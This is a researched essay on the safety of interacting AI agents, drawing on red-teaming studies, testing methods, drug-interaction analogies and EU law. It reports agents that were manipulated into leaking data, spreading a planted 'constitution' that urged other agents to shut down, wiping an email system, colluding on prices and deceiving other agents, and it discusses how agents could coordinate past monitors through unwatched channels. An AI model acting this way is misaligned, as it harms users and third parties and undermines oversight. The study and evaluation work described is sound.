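In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) studied agents in conditions closer to everyday use. They set up six agents with OpenClaw, a free program that connects a language model to chat, email, files and a lasting memory. Each agent had a human owner and its own virtual machine, where it could run almost any command. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers interacted with the agents and tried to make them misbehave. Four of the agents ran on Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, and two on Claude Opus 4.6.

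The researchers found at least ten significant security breaches. Most involved a person manipulating one agent. For example, an agent refused to reveal a Social Security number from an email, but handed over the whole email, including the number, when a researcher asked for the full message. Another agent, Ash, detected a researcher posing as its owner in one chat channel, but accepted the same impersonation in a new channel.

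Some of these failures spread to other agents. A researcher persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" for the chat server and to keep a link to it in memory. The researcher could still edit the document, and added a "holiday" on which Ash should try to get other agents to shut down. Ash sent one of them a manipulative email. It also shared the link with a third agent without being told to. A test of that third agent alone would not have included a friendly agent sharing a corrupted set of rules.

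In another test, a researcher told two agents to answer each other's messages with a comment and a further question. They kept going for at least nine days and designed a system for coordinating agents, which nobody had requested. They used only about 60,000 tokens, far fewer than Anthropic's bug-hunting agents processed, but it is worrying that their instructions gave them no reason to stop.

The researchers thought of this test after an owner saw two agents apparently stuck in a loop, panicked and shut one down. It later turned out that a person had been prompting them every few messages. Observers can easily mistake human influence for something the agents are doing among themselves.

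Contact between agents sometimes made them safer. One Claude agent taught another to download research papers, and the two worked out why instructions that succeeded on one machine failed on the other. On another occasion, one of them warned that a researcher was manipulating its partner, and they agreed on a safety policy. An agent also decoded a hidden instruction meant for other agents, recognised its malicious purpose and refused to post it.

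Shapira and colleagues set out to show what can go wrong, not to measure how often it does. Their software was unreliable, and the agents seldom did much without a person prompting them. The study is therefore good evidence that these failures are possible in realistic conditions, but it gives little evidence about how groups of agents behave when people leave them alone.

### Do more capable models get along better?

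Several of Anthropic's results suggest that agents that do well alone can do worse in a group. In one test, groups of four agents had to choose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts they all shared favored the worse option, while facts known to only one agent each favored the better one. A lone agent with all the facts chose correctly almost every time. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups of the other models 17–36% of the time, which is worse than chance. The groups failed because agents didn't mention what only they knew, or because the others didn't take it seriously.

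In another test, an agent used reports from four scouts to make decisions, such as which route to take. One of the scouts sometimes lied. Nobody warned the agent, but it could have noticed that the reports conflicted. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 stayed close to 85% accurate, while the Sonnet models dropped to 62%.

Progress between models was less consistent when agents had to work on the same files. Anthropic gave groups of up to 80 agents 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game, and all the games were bad. Agents running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed hundreds of changes, many of which conflicted, and abandoned most of them. Agents running Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided such conflicts mainly by each keeping to their own files. Only agents running Sonnet 5, a smaller class of model than Mythos, shared files extensively and still got most of their changes accepted.

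Greater ability also makes agents better at fighting. Anthropic notes that more capable models can take forceful action more quickly, as the early lockouts by Mythos agents show. And where the public needs agents to compete, understanding one another's intentions better would probably help them collude.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from capability, because newer models differ from older ones in how their developer trained them to behave as well as in skill. The cartels in Vending-Bench Arena appeared and disappeared with particular kinds of training. A comparison of six models from one company can't separate the two causes, so it would be unwise to expect the next model to avoid conflict just because it is more capable.

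### How much of this involves different developers?

The strongest evidence of harm from interactions between separately built systems comes from programs much simpler than language models. Many competing firms owned the programs that traded in the flash crash, and two unrelated sellers' pricing programs drove up the price of the fly book on Amazon. The German petrol stations also competed with one another, but they may have used the same pricing software.

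Most of the evidence on language models comes from copies of the same model interacting. All of Anthropic's agents were Claude models, and the three agents in each conflict over the codebase were identical. Shapira and colleagues used models from two developers but kept them on separate chat servers, so the incidents between agents in the lab involved Kimi with Kimi or Claude with Claude. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on several models, all from OpenAI.

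Some of these results should carry over to mixed groups better than others. An agent can match a rival's price if it can read the price and see the advantage, so agents from different developers could probably do it too. Identical choices should become less common as the models become more varied. The truces are harder to predict. Three copies of Mythos 5 are likely to find the same settlement reasonable, but Aharon and colleagues found that models from different families match each other's choices less often. A Claude agent that offers a truce to another company's agent therefore has less reason to expect the same offer back.

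Agents with unrelated owners already meet outside the laboratory, though usually nobody measures what happens. During the *Agents of Chaos* study, a researcher asked an agent named Ash to delete an email containing a fictional secret password, and Ash wiped its email set-up to protect the secret. Ash then described this in a post on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The next day, acquaintances told the team that an agent from outside the lab had put Ash on its "arrests" list for stealing credentials.

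## What would a developer have to know, and how could it find out?

The researchers who ran Ash could not have tested it with the agent that put it on an "arrests" list, because they did not know that agent existed. A developer that wants to predict how its system will behave around other systems has to know, among many other things, which ones it will meet.

| What the developer needs to know | Who knows it today |
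|---|---|
| Which other systems its own will meet | Marketplaces and platforms, for agents that hold accounts and identify themselves. On the open internet, nobody |
| What those systems can do, and which tools, accounts and data they can use | Their developers know the test results. The customers who run them choose the tools and permissions |
| How they treat other agents | Their developers, if they have tested it |
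| Which resources and channels the systems share | The owner of each market, network or server, for that one resource |
| How each system will change with updates | Each developer, for its own next release |
| Which public algorithms and hardware could combine with a system into something dangerous | The ingredients are public, but nobody has the job of assessing them |

Some of this knowledge may not exist in a form that anyone could share. Torges points out that a system's rules for accepting or refusing a bargain may be only implicit in what it learned, so even its own developer can't look them up. A developer may also be unaware of a channel it owns, as OpenAI found with its agents' message board.

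Reid and colleagues call the resulting problem a "joint evaluation gap". No organisation sees enough of the others' agents to test all the agents together, or even to build accurate imitations of the others. They describe a similar gap after release, when an organisation may have a complete record of its own agents and still not see the wider pattern they belong to. For example, a shop's log shows that its agent matched a rival's price, but not that every shop in town did the same.

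Better documentation would fill in some of the table. Hammond and colleagues recommend "ecosystem graphs", which map how datasets, models and products depend on one another, and "reward reports", which document agents that keep learning after release. An ecosystem graph could show that ten services rely on one model and might fail together, but it would not show how two agents behave when they interact.

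### Watching for the missing piece

The last row of the table comes from Critch and Krueger, who call for well-deliberated and respected assessments of publicly available algorithms and hardware, including whether people or systems could combine them into a prepotent system that humanity could not survive.

Assessors could start from the abilities each powerful system lacks, since comparing everything public with everything else would be hopeless. If twenty systems are each safe because they lack about five abilities, assessors would have a watch list of about a hundred abilities to check new releases for.

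*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes the kind of claim that such a list would protect, an inability argument, in which the developer argues that its system could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting. The argument has to stay true while the system learns and while other people modify it or build software around it. Clymer and colleagues suggest that developers could argue that advances in such software will be too small to matter, or monitor progress and reassess.

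Monitoring would have helped Group A only if its staff had found Group B's algorithm before their system did. A system that reads new code as soon as it appears might find the algorithm weeks before the staff do.

### Counting the combinations

Suppose twenty systems might interact. They form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. There are 2²⁰ − 21, or 1,048,555, groups of two or more, because each system is either in a group or out of it, and the empty group and the 20 single systems don't count. At one test a day, testing the pairs would take about six months, the groups of three about three years, and all the groups nearly 2,900 years.

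The testing would also never end. When one developer updates its system, 524,287 of those groups contain the new version and need testing again. If three versions of every system stay in use, there are 1,710 pairs of versions from different developers and over a trillion groups.

One run per group isn't enough, either. To be 95% confident that a pair fails in fewer than one encounter in 1,000, a tester needs about 3,000 runs without a failure, because a pair that fails at exactly that rate has about a 5% chance (0.999^3,000) of passing them all. Testing 190 pairs would take 570,000 runs. The results can also depend on which system plays which role, as they did for Stastny's agents.

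Half a million short runs is a large but not unreasonable job, since developers can run thousands of agents at once, and the systems in most of the million groups will never interact. It is harder to get access to the other systems and to decide which situations to test. Two agents can meet in a market, a codebase or an email thread, with any instructions their owners might write.

### Ways to narrow the search

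An interaction test is a test of how a system behaves together with other systems. Testers have several ways to reduce the number of interaction tests they need.

The most obvious approach is to test only pairs. This catches price spirals between two sellers and conflicts between two sets of driving rules, but it misses any problem that needs three parties. In the chemistry example, any two of the three systems would lack something the third supplies, so all three pairs would pass.

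Testers could instead use **reference partners**, a fixed set of standard agents that every developer tests against. With five of them, twenty systems need 100 tests, and a new release needs only five. But real partners may be very different from the standard ones, and developers may train their systems to do well with those five in particular.

Reid and colleagues suggest that a developer that can't test its agent with the real partners should build a range of plausible ones, possibly including copies of its own agent. They accept that this is less valid than a joint test, because the results depend on guesses about how other people's agents work. Copies seem a particularly poor choice, because Hu's Hanabi agents played so badly with unfamiliar partners.

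A developer can test its system with other companies' models, not just copies of its own, without asking permission to see inside them. Most leading companies sell access to their models, so the developer can run one alongside its own in a simulated market. The test would still leave out the finished agent, whose behaviour also depends on its owner's instructions, its tools and what it has stored in memory.

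**Testing by shared resource** means measuring how much each agent uses and adding up the results, instead of testing agents in groups. Suppose a reservoir can supply 100 units of water a day and twenty agents each draw 6. Any two agents draw only 12 together, but all twenty draw 120, which is more than the reservoir can supply. The method works as long as each agent draws the same amount whatever the others do. Reid and colleagues cite research suggesting that agents may take more of a resource when they see others overusing it. They also describe GovSim, a set of simulations in which language models shared a fishery, a pasture or a limit on pollution. With neutral instructions, the models quickly used up the resource in most rounds, although a sustainable strategy was available.

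To see responses like these, testers need to simulate a whole population. The results are only as reliable as the assumptions about who takes part and what they want, and Hammond and colleagues call for studies of how well such simulations match real use.

AI can do some of the work of designing tests. In *Fig*, Gu, Wang and Ouporov (2026) built a system that takes a plain-language description of a behaviour, such as betrayal, and creates or selects games meant to elicit it. The system can change the rules, the opponents and the instructions. The six behaviours tested included sabotage and covert coordination, but also ordinary cooperation. On average across the six, models attempted the target behaviour in 45.2% of valid episodes.

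That figure is weak evidence of how often agents would betray one another in ordinary business, because the games are designed to provoke betrayal. Where matched games without the changes were available, the changes raised the rate of attempts by 10.9% on average, so models were evidently making a fair number of attempts without the extra provocation.

Such comparisons are rarer than they should be. *SoK* (2026), a review of security in systems with several agents, reports that evaluations often show a failure without showing that interaction contributed to it. Suppose system A does harm in 20% of its runs with system B. If A also does harm in 19% of runs with a simple scripted partner, B contributes little to the harm. If the rate with the scripted partner is 1%, the combination matters. The review adds that some failures have no single-party version to compare with. For these, it recommends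 that testers keep the group together and vary one relationship at a time.

### How drug makers solve a similar problem

Patients often take several medicines, and two drugs that are safe separately can be dangerous together. Drug makers, like AI developers, face a huge number of possible combinations, but they have a way to deal with them.

The international rules are in the European Medicines Agency's *ICH M12 Guideline on drug interaction studies* (2024). It states that "clinical evaluation of all possible combinations of drugs is not feasible". Instead, it starts with how drugs affect each other. The body uses a limited number of proteins, called enzymes, to break down many drugs. If one drug blocks an enzyme, another drug that depends on it builds up in the blood. If a drug makes the body produce more of the enzyme, the body may clear the other drug before it can work.

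The procedure runs roughly as follows:

1. Laboratory tests show which enzymes break down the new drug, and whether the new drug blocks or boosts any enzymes itself.
2. The maker gives volunteers the new drug together with an "index drug", a standard partner with a well-understood effect. To see whether other drugs could disturb the new one, it chooses a strong blocker or booster of the relevant enzyme. To see whether the new drug disturbs others, it chooses a drug that is especially sensitive to changes in that enzyme.
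3. The maker extends the result to drugs it has not tested. If a strong blocker of an enzyme has no effect on the new drug, it can generally assume that weaker blockers of the same enzyme have none either.
4. Where useful, the maker also tests drugs that patients are likely to take at the same time.

The third step saves most of the work and relies on a scale of how strongly a drug blocks an enzyme. For an important family of enzymes, a strong blocker raises a sensitive drug's total exposure in the blood at least fivefold, a moderate one two- to fivefold, and a weak one 1.25- to twofold. Suppose a thousand drugs on the market depend on five enzymes. Testing a new drug with each of those drugs would take a thousand studies, while testing it in both roles for each enzyme would take at most ten.

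Makers also decide the range within which a change needs no action, which the guideline calls the "no-effect boundary". When a change falls outside it, doctors may adjust the dose, give the two drugs at different times or avoid the combination.

The same idea also works surprisingly well for simple programs. Without knowing that the other existed, each Amazon seller could have tested its pricing program against two standard rivals, one that always charges 30% more than its competitor and one that always charges slightly less. Profnath's program would have raised its price by about 30% a round against the first, and bordeebook's by about 27% a round against the second.

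### Where the comparison with drugs fails

An AI agent may change its strategy after every message, and so may its partner, whereas a drug's chemistry stays the same whatever other drugs a patient takes. According to *Interactive Evaluation Requires a Design Science* (2026), the defining feature of tests with several agents is that the tested system's actions can alter its counterparts' beliefs, strategies and future behaviour. A result from the first ten minutes may therefore not hold an hour later.

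Agents also can't be ranked by strength the way blockers can, where a drug that is safe with the strongest is safe with the weaker ones. An agent that resists a hostile partner may still give way to a friendly one. For example, Ash passed its corrupted "constitution" to another agent just by sharing a link. Training an agent for the worst partner can even do harm, as when it contributed to Claude's cartels in Vending-Bench Arena.

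Drug makers also know most of the routes of interaction they need to test, but nobody knows most of those routes for agents that read text. Finally, a drug keeps its formula for decades, while a model may change several times a year.

Drug testing also has gaps, some of which resemble the AI problem. EMA notes that no index drugs exist for several enzymes or for transporters, the proteins that carry drugs in and out of cells, so results there are harder to extend to other drugs. Most studies cover two drugs, although many patients take more. The guideline covers how drugs change one another's levels in the body, but not how their effects combine. *Future directions in drug-drug interaction evaluations*, a review from the industry's perspective, also describes the difficulty posed by compounds that block and boost enzymes at the same time.

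A doctor or pharmacist can also usually see a list of everything a patient takes and check it for known problems. There is no equivalent list for AI systems that interact on the open internet.

Reference partners therefore work best for narrow channels, such as prices, bids or requests to a shared queue, where testers can say what an extreme partner would do. For agents that talk, reference partners can still reveal problems, but good results with them don't rule out problems with other partners.

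### Arguing that a collection of systems is safe

Developers can't test everything, so they also need a way to argue from the tests they have. Engineers in several industries write a safety case, a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause serious harm in a particular setting. Clymer and colleagues adapted the method to AI catastrophes, using an acceptable level of risk such as 0.1% over a set period.

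Their safety case covers everything that one developer wants to release, including the models, the software around them and the people who supervise them. They call this a macrosystem. The developer divides it into smaller parts, such as an agent and the monitor that checks its outputs, and argues that no part would cause a catastrophe by itself. It then has to argue the same about the parts together, in three steps:

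1. *Identify strategies* that would be easier for many systems than for one. Many agents might attack at the same moment, before staff can respond. They might threaten to shut down hospitals or power grids that depend on them, or pool what they know to design a weapon that none of them could design alone.
2. *Estimate collective capabilities.* The developer can measure how the quality of the agents' research changes as their number rises from 10 to 100 to 1,000. It can also estimate whether the agents could exchange enough forbidden messages to organise themselves without a monitor noticing.
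3. *Predict collective behaviour.* Even if the agents could carry out such a strategy, the developer may be able to argue that they wouldn't. It has to rule out the likely causes of many agents misbehaving at once. The agents might all have been pretending to be well behaved, or a harmful instruction might spread from agent to agent like a virus.

The second step makes even a poor monitor look excellent, but it assumes that each message has an independent chance of being caught. Suppose a monitor has a 1% chance of catching each forbidden message, independently of the others, and a plot needs 1,000 of them. The chance that every message gets through is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about one in 23,000. But if the agents find a channel that nobody is watching, as OpenAI's did, the assumption fails and all the messages get through.

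Measuring large groups of agents is difficult because the agents might hide what they can do. Clymer and colleagues think that testing a random sample of the agents' outputs would catch the worst cases.

The third step draws on the causes of correlated failure. For instance, to argue that a harmful instruction would not spread far, a developer could show that its agents don't all share the same weakness, that it monitors and limits their communication, and that it can quarantine infected agents in time. Running different models would help avoid a shared weakness.

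All three steps become much harder when the systems belong to different developers. Anyone can imagine joint strategies, but measuring what the agents achieve together requires access to both companies' agents. A developer also can't read the messages or sample the outputs of agents it doesn't run.

Yet under Clymer and colleagues' definitions, a developer still has to address the problem. A macrosystem causes a catastrophe if the catastrophe would have been unlikely without the direct involvement of its AI systems. If a disaster requires both company A's agents and company B's, it therefore counts against both safety cases. Each company then has to make and justify assumptions about the other's agents, which neither can do well from public information.

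Their examples are also mostly of agents that misbehave. Neither the Amazon programs nor the trading programs in the flash crash had a strategy for causing harm, so a developer that began the first step by asking only how its agents might deliberately cause harm would have overlooked both cases. It should also ask which ordinary, permitted actions would be harmful if every agent took them at once.

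A developer can at least state in its safety case what would make the case invalid. Group A could have written that its case held only while its system lacked a particular ability. Clymer and colleagues recommend that auditors keep checking whether a safety case still holds and withdraw approval if new evidence undermines it. The release of Group B's algorithm would have been such evidence.

### Have developers tested their systems together?

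In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on models the other had already released. OpenAI (2025) called this a first-of-its-kind joint evaluation. The two companies published their findings on the same day.

*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports Anthropic's half of the exercise, which tested four OpenAI models for tendencies such as flattering users, helping with misuse and acting to preserve themselves. An automated auditor based on Claude played the user and simulated the surroundings in about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and 250 longer ones. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini did as well as or better than Anthropic's models overall, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with harmful requests.

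Models from two companies exchanged thousands of messages in this exercise, but Claude took part only as an examiner. The exercise never placed both companies' agents in a shared environment, each working for its own customer and with its own goals. The results show how OpenAI's models respond to difficult people and situations. They help fill in the table's row on abilities but are little help in predicting how the two companies' products would bargain or share a server.

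Encouragingly, both companies relaxed some of their external safety filters so the other could run its tests, and they exchanged results before publication to avoid misunderstandings. But Bowman and colleagues could not use tests that rely on a model's private reasoning, and they left out OpenAI's strongest reasoning model, o3-pro, because their software did not work with it. An interaction test would face the same obstacles, and private reasoning is often the best evidence of whether two agents have agreed on something.

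Governments have also cooperated on tests. In late 2024, the US and British AI safety institutes jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. In 2025, institutes from several countries jointly tested AI agents for problems such as leaking sensitive information. In both cases, the institutes tested each system on its own.

Some developers now include tests with several agents in their system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 describes a test in which the company told the model to pursue a narrow goal single-mindedly. The model was more willing than earlier models to manipulate or deceive the other participants.

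Outsiders have gone further in running agents from different developers together. Andon Labs, the company behind Vending-Bench Arena, has put models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in the same simulated market. The AI Village, run by the organisation Sage, has kept agents from several developers in a shared environment for more than a year, with lasting memory and real tools. Reid and colleagues report that when the Village's agents were asked to interact with agents elsewhere, they built a public contact page with rules for getting in touch, and revised the rules when they caused difficulties.

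Researchers have observed different developers' models interacting, but mostly in games and demonstrations that outsiders run. A test closer to real use would bring together the finished agents, with the tools and instructions their customers give them, and run them long enough for habits to form. Reid and colleagues add that the agents' goals must really conflict, because collusion, deceptive bargaining and overuse of shared resources appear only then. Hammond and colleagues expect commercial secrecy to hinder such testing, even though the companies may need one another's help to do it safely.

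### What does EU law require developers to document?

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide whom to hire. Their providers must write technical documentation before release. The European Commission's *Annex IV* requires this documentation to describe, among other things and where applicable, how the system interacts, or can be used to interact, with outside hardware and software, "including with other AI systems".

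Providers must also monitor high-risk systems after release. Article 72 of the Act, reproduced online in the Future of Life Institute's *Chapter IX*, requires this monitoring to include, "where relevant", an analysis of the interaction with other AI systems.

These provisions call for a description in advance and an analysis afterwards, but neither specifically requires a test with another company's system. A provider could supply the description by listing the services its product connects to. The list would help someone map shared channels, but Group A could have given an honest description without mentioning an algorithm that nobody had published yet.

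An amending law in force since 27 July 2026, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postpones the obligations for high-risk systems and lets smaller companies give the Annex IV information in a simpler form. The Commission had proposed moving the documentation duty from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to *Technical documentation (Annex IV)*, a compliance guide written before the law passed. The monitoring duty may follow a different timetable. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks such laws, lists it as applying since 2 August 2026 to high-risk AI in certain products that EU safety laws already cover.

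General-purpose models, on which most agents run, come under separate rules that have applied since August 2025. A voluntary code of practice helps developers of the most capable models meet those rules. It lists a model's tendency to collude with other AI systems, and miscoordination or conflict between systems, as possible sources of large-scale risk. The code covers interactions between AI systems more directly than Annex IV does, but developers who follow it consider these tendencies when they assess their own models, and don't have to test those models together with another developer's.

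The amended Act makes some companies share what they know. If another company turns an existing system into a high-risk one, the original provider must tell that company about the system's known limitations and failures and give it technical access for testing, unless the provider has clearly ruled out such a use. Companies that supply parts of a high-risk system must agree in writing with the system's provider on the information and access the provider needs.

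These duties apply along the supply chain. Two sellers whose pricing programs only react to each other have no contract that could contain such promises. People who publish tools or components, other than general-purpose models, under a free and open-source licence are also exempt from the duty to make a written agreement. Group B published its algorithm as open source, so that duty would not require it to tell Group A anything, even if Group A's system counted as high-risk.

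## Why do developers not prevent this already, and who answers for the harm?

EU law makes companies in the same supply chain share some information, but a developer can still release an agent without testing it alongside a rival's. Many developers will skip such tests because whoever runs one pays the full cost, while others get most of the benefit.

### What one test is worth

Suppose five developers have released agents that interact, and they would bear any resulting harm equally. One of them could run an interaction test that would cost it $10 million and reduce the expected harm by $30 million. Its own share of that reduction is only $6 million, so it declines, even though the test would leave the five developers $20 million better off in total.

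| Developers sharing the harm | Tester saves | Tester's gain or loss after paying $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $30 million | +$20 million |
| 2 | $15 million | +$5 million |
| 3 | $10 million | 0 |
| 5 | $6 million | −$4 million |
| 10 | $3 million | −$7 million |

The group gains $20 million from the test in every row, but with more than three developers, none has a reason to run it alone. Even two developers may each wait for the other to run the test, because each would save $15 million if the other ran it but only $5 million if it ran the test itself.

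This is an old problem. As Dasdan (2025) recounts in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, Mancur Olson explained in 1965 why rational people contribute too little to what benefits a whole group. Elinor Ostrom later showed that communities can look after a shared resource under conditions such as a small group, clear boundaries and ways to monitor members. The leading AI developers are a small group, but it has no clear boundary because anyone can publish an algorithm.

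Full liability would change the result. If one developer had to pay for all the harm its test could have prevented, it would run the test, because spending $10 million would save it $30 million.

An agreement among all five developers to test would also work. Suppose each test prevents a different $30 million of harm. Each developer then pays $10 million for its own test and saves $6 million from each of the five tests, for a net gain of $20 million. But a developer that skips its test while the other four run theirs gains $24 million, so the agreement needs enforcement. If one test is enough for all five, they can split its cost, and each pays $2 million to save $6 million.

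All of this optimistically assumes that the developers bear all the harm. If more than two-thirds of it falls on other people, each $10 million test saves the five developers less than $10 million in total, so even a perfectly enforced agreement would cost them more than it saves them. In the case of the German petrol stations, customers paid the higher prices and the stations earned more.

But a test can also improve the product. In the original example, the tester is $4 million short, so it would run the test if the results made its agent $5 million more valuable to customers. Developers therefore have good reason to fix interactions that annoy their own users, and much less reason to look for those that hurt other people. A race between developers would further weaken their reasons to test, because testing also takes time.

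### What companies have researched

Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, sorted 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Thirty-one were about improving the human feedback that developers use in training, and 19 were about understanding how models work inside. None was mainly about the safety of interacting systems.

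The companies were doing more than that zero indicates, and they don't publish everything. DeepMind had a team working on game theory and multi-agent systems, which had built Melting Pot, a set of tests for tendencies such as cooperation. This work fell outside the search criteria. Senior people from Anthropic and Google DeepMind also sat on the board of the Cooperative AI Foundation, which supports research on the subject.

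Delaney and colleagues also asked what companies stood to gain from such research. When one system fails, everybody knows whose it is, but when several fail together it may not be clear whom to blame, so a company's reputation is less at risk. Unclear responsibility also makes effective regulation harder to write, which removes another reason to do the research. Companies do have some incentive, because agents that cooperate well are more useful products. The researchers expected the subject to become more relevant to companies as they built more agents. But they did not expect the incentives to study it to grow much, and they thought the problem of blame might remain.

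The count is consistent with the calculation above but is only weak evidence for it. The same review found no papers on controlling models that a company can't trust, and only one on building misaligned models to study them. Both topics concern a company's own models, so the company would keep much more of the benefit, and something other than the externality must have held that research back. AI agents were also new in 2024, which may also help explain the count.

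Anthropic's experiments on groups of Claude agents came later, in 2026. The calculation would predict such experiments, because a company whose own agents get in one another's way is close to the first row of the table. However, it is also easier for a company to run its own models.

There has been little wider research either. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), a review of how research on AI safety and AI ethics connects, found only six papers that linked the two fields on the theme that individual safety does not establish collective safety, the rarest theme in the review. About one in seven papers dealt with how competitive races undermine safety.

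### Diffusion of responsibility

Critch and Russell classify the 2010 flash crash as a case of diffusion of responsibility, their term for harm from AI technology that no unified group is primarily accountable for. They suggest that a lack of responsibility can also cause such harm. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes one way this could happen: people lose a reason to be careful if nobody expects to be fined or imprisoned for what an AI system decides.

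One of Critch and Russell's two stories is about discrimination. Scientists release a free algorithm that uses public and purchasable data to answer questions about people. Employers use it to ask whether an applicant is likely to be arrested in the next year. Innocent people who resemble past offenders struggle to find work, and some steal to meet basic needs. The police use the same algorithm to decide whom to investigate, so they arrest more unemployed people. News of the arrests feeds back into the predictions, and the people arrested find it even harder to get a job.

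Suppose a town has twenty employers, and each rejects anyone whose predicted chance of arrest is above 5%. One rejection would do little harm to an applicant at 6%, because he could apply elsewhere. Twenty rejections leave him without work, and his chance of arrest may then rise to 10%. If blamed, each employer can truthfully say that it turned down one applicant and that the prediction it used was, if anything, too low, and the scientists who developed the prediction can say that they never rejected anybody.

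In the production web, a story about automated firms that trade mostly with one another, blame is even harder to place. The firms' software learned its goals by imitating business leaders, and those goals are a vague mixture of profit, size, market share and status. Auditors find no records that a person can follow. Board members can't tell whether their own companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. Even after everyone agrees that the web is harmful, they still have to agree on when and how to shut it down, and the shutdown itself might cause famine or war.

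*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts about who is responsible for 24 AI risks. For nearly all of them, the median answer was that developers of general-purpose AI are highly or primarily responsible. But this describes developers as a group, so even if all five developers in the example are highly responsible, each can still wait for the other four to act.

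### Processes that carry on without any particular company

Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* had made the more radical argument in 2021 that some processes tend to reach the same result whoever carries out the steps. He compares them to a group of friends walking to a restaurant. Different people lead at different times, and if one wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, so the group still arrives.

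He tells the production web story three times with different details. In the first version, companies automate their managers before their engineers, and in the second they do the reverse. In the third, banks automate to keep up with the new firms rather than lose their business, and governments demand detailed reports. Some countries then loosen their rules to attract the firms, and stricter countries have to follow or fall behind. All three versions end in the same disaster because competition keeps rewarding whoever produces faster and more cheaply. If one company shut down or was corrected, another would fill the gap.

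Critch therefore suggests trying to make every agent care strongly about human survival, and also reducing the competitive pressure and changing the rules under which the agents deal with each other. He thinks both approaches are valuable and arguably necessary.

These are stories, and Critch chose their endings, so they are not evidence that real markets behave this way. For any real case, it helps to ask whether the harm would have continued with a different participant. The Amazon price spiral would not have continued, since either program would have behaved well with many other rivals. The high petrol prices are more likely to have continued, because any two stations that respond to price cuts within minutes have little to gain from cutting. Reid and colleagues describe another way harm could persist as participants change. Colluding agents could shape the reputation scores, lists of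 tools and informal norms that newcomers rely on, and the arrangement could then outlast the agents that created it.

Another good objection, to the stories themselves, is that a company whose AI really served its owners would presumably warn them that the air was running out, and the owners would want the company to stop. The best answer is that owners can give up control one reasonable step at a time. Suppose a board reviews its automated chief executive's plans every week, while a competitor's board reviews them once a year and closes deals sooner. The first board may decide to meet less often too, even though both boards would prefer that everyone met weekly. This explains how control could weaken, but the argument also needs to explain why owners who could see a catastrophe coming would all fail to agree on a halt.

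### Is this just ordinary market failure?

An economist might say that this is an old problem. Factories polluted rivers, and governments responded with taxes, safety rules and lawsuits. Critch and Russell partly agree. They point out that a little lead in food does slow damage that nobody could detect from a single meal, so regulators tested food and required records. They want governments to eventually regulate algorithms in a similar way.

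The objection seems right about the cause of the problem, but whether the usual tools will work depends on the harm. To tax pollution, a government has to measure what each factory emits, and it has nothing to measure when somebody publishes an algorithm like Group B's. Competition law can miss harm too. In Critch's story, the production web sells people cheap goods, so lawyers who must show that consumers are worse off have no case.

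Lawsuits also work only if the defendant can pay. A company worth $10 billion can lose at most $10 billion, so if its agents might contribute to $100 billion of damage, the threat of a lawsuit reflects only a tenth of the harm. Compensation also comes after the harm, which is too late if the harm is irreversible. Existing tools should mostly be enough for burst pipes and damaged cars. But carbon emissions are also an ordinary market failure, and they continue even though the remedies have been known for decades.

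### When two products cause harm only together

The most relevant new law is the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive. It applies to products that companies place on the EU market or put into service from 9 December 2026. A 1985 directive still covers older products.

The directive treats software as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but they don't have to prove that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. To decide this, courts must consider "the reasonably foreseeable effect on the product of other products" if people can be expected to use the products together, including by connecting them.

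This wording covers how other products affect the product in question. It doesn't mention how that product affects them, but courts must consider all the circumstances and could take this into account too.

Suppose a flat has a heating agent from one company and a window agent from another. To save energy, the heating agent switches off while a window is open. The window agent keeps a window open until the air is dry. With the heating off the air stays damp, so the window stays open all night, the pipes freeze and burst, and the owner suffers €20,000 of damage. The result depends on which product a court finds defective:

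- *Both.* The owner can claim the full €20,000 from either maker, which lawyers call joint and several liability. The maker that pays can then try to recover part of it from the other under national law.
- *Only the heating agent*, perhaps because its maker should have expected people to leave windows open in winter. Its maker owes the full amount, and the court can't reduce this because somebody else's conduct also contributed.
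- *Neither.* The owner gets nothing under the directive, though national law may allow another kind of claim.

So two makers whose products cause harm together are jointly liable only if each is liable in its own right. The rule on other products makes that more likely, since a court that looked at each agent in isolation might find nothing wrong with either.

Liability of this kind makes developers pay for some of the harm to outsiders, which no private agreement between developers would do. But joint liability protects victims better than it encourages testing. If the five developers in the first example were all liable for the $30 million and later divided the bill equally, each would again pay $6 million, which is less than the $10 million a test costs, so again none would test. The incentive to test would be stronger if national law made developers that had not tested pay a larger share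 of the bill.

Victims also get help with proof. If a claim is plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, and if the defendant refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the victim needs to show only that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. According to the preamble of the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), victims can show this difficulty without explaining how the AI system works. But the disclosure rules do not cover third parties, so somebody who sues only the heating company has to rely on national law to get the window company's records. Those records may be the only way to see what the two agents did.

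### What the directive leaves out

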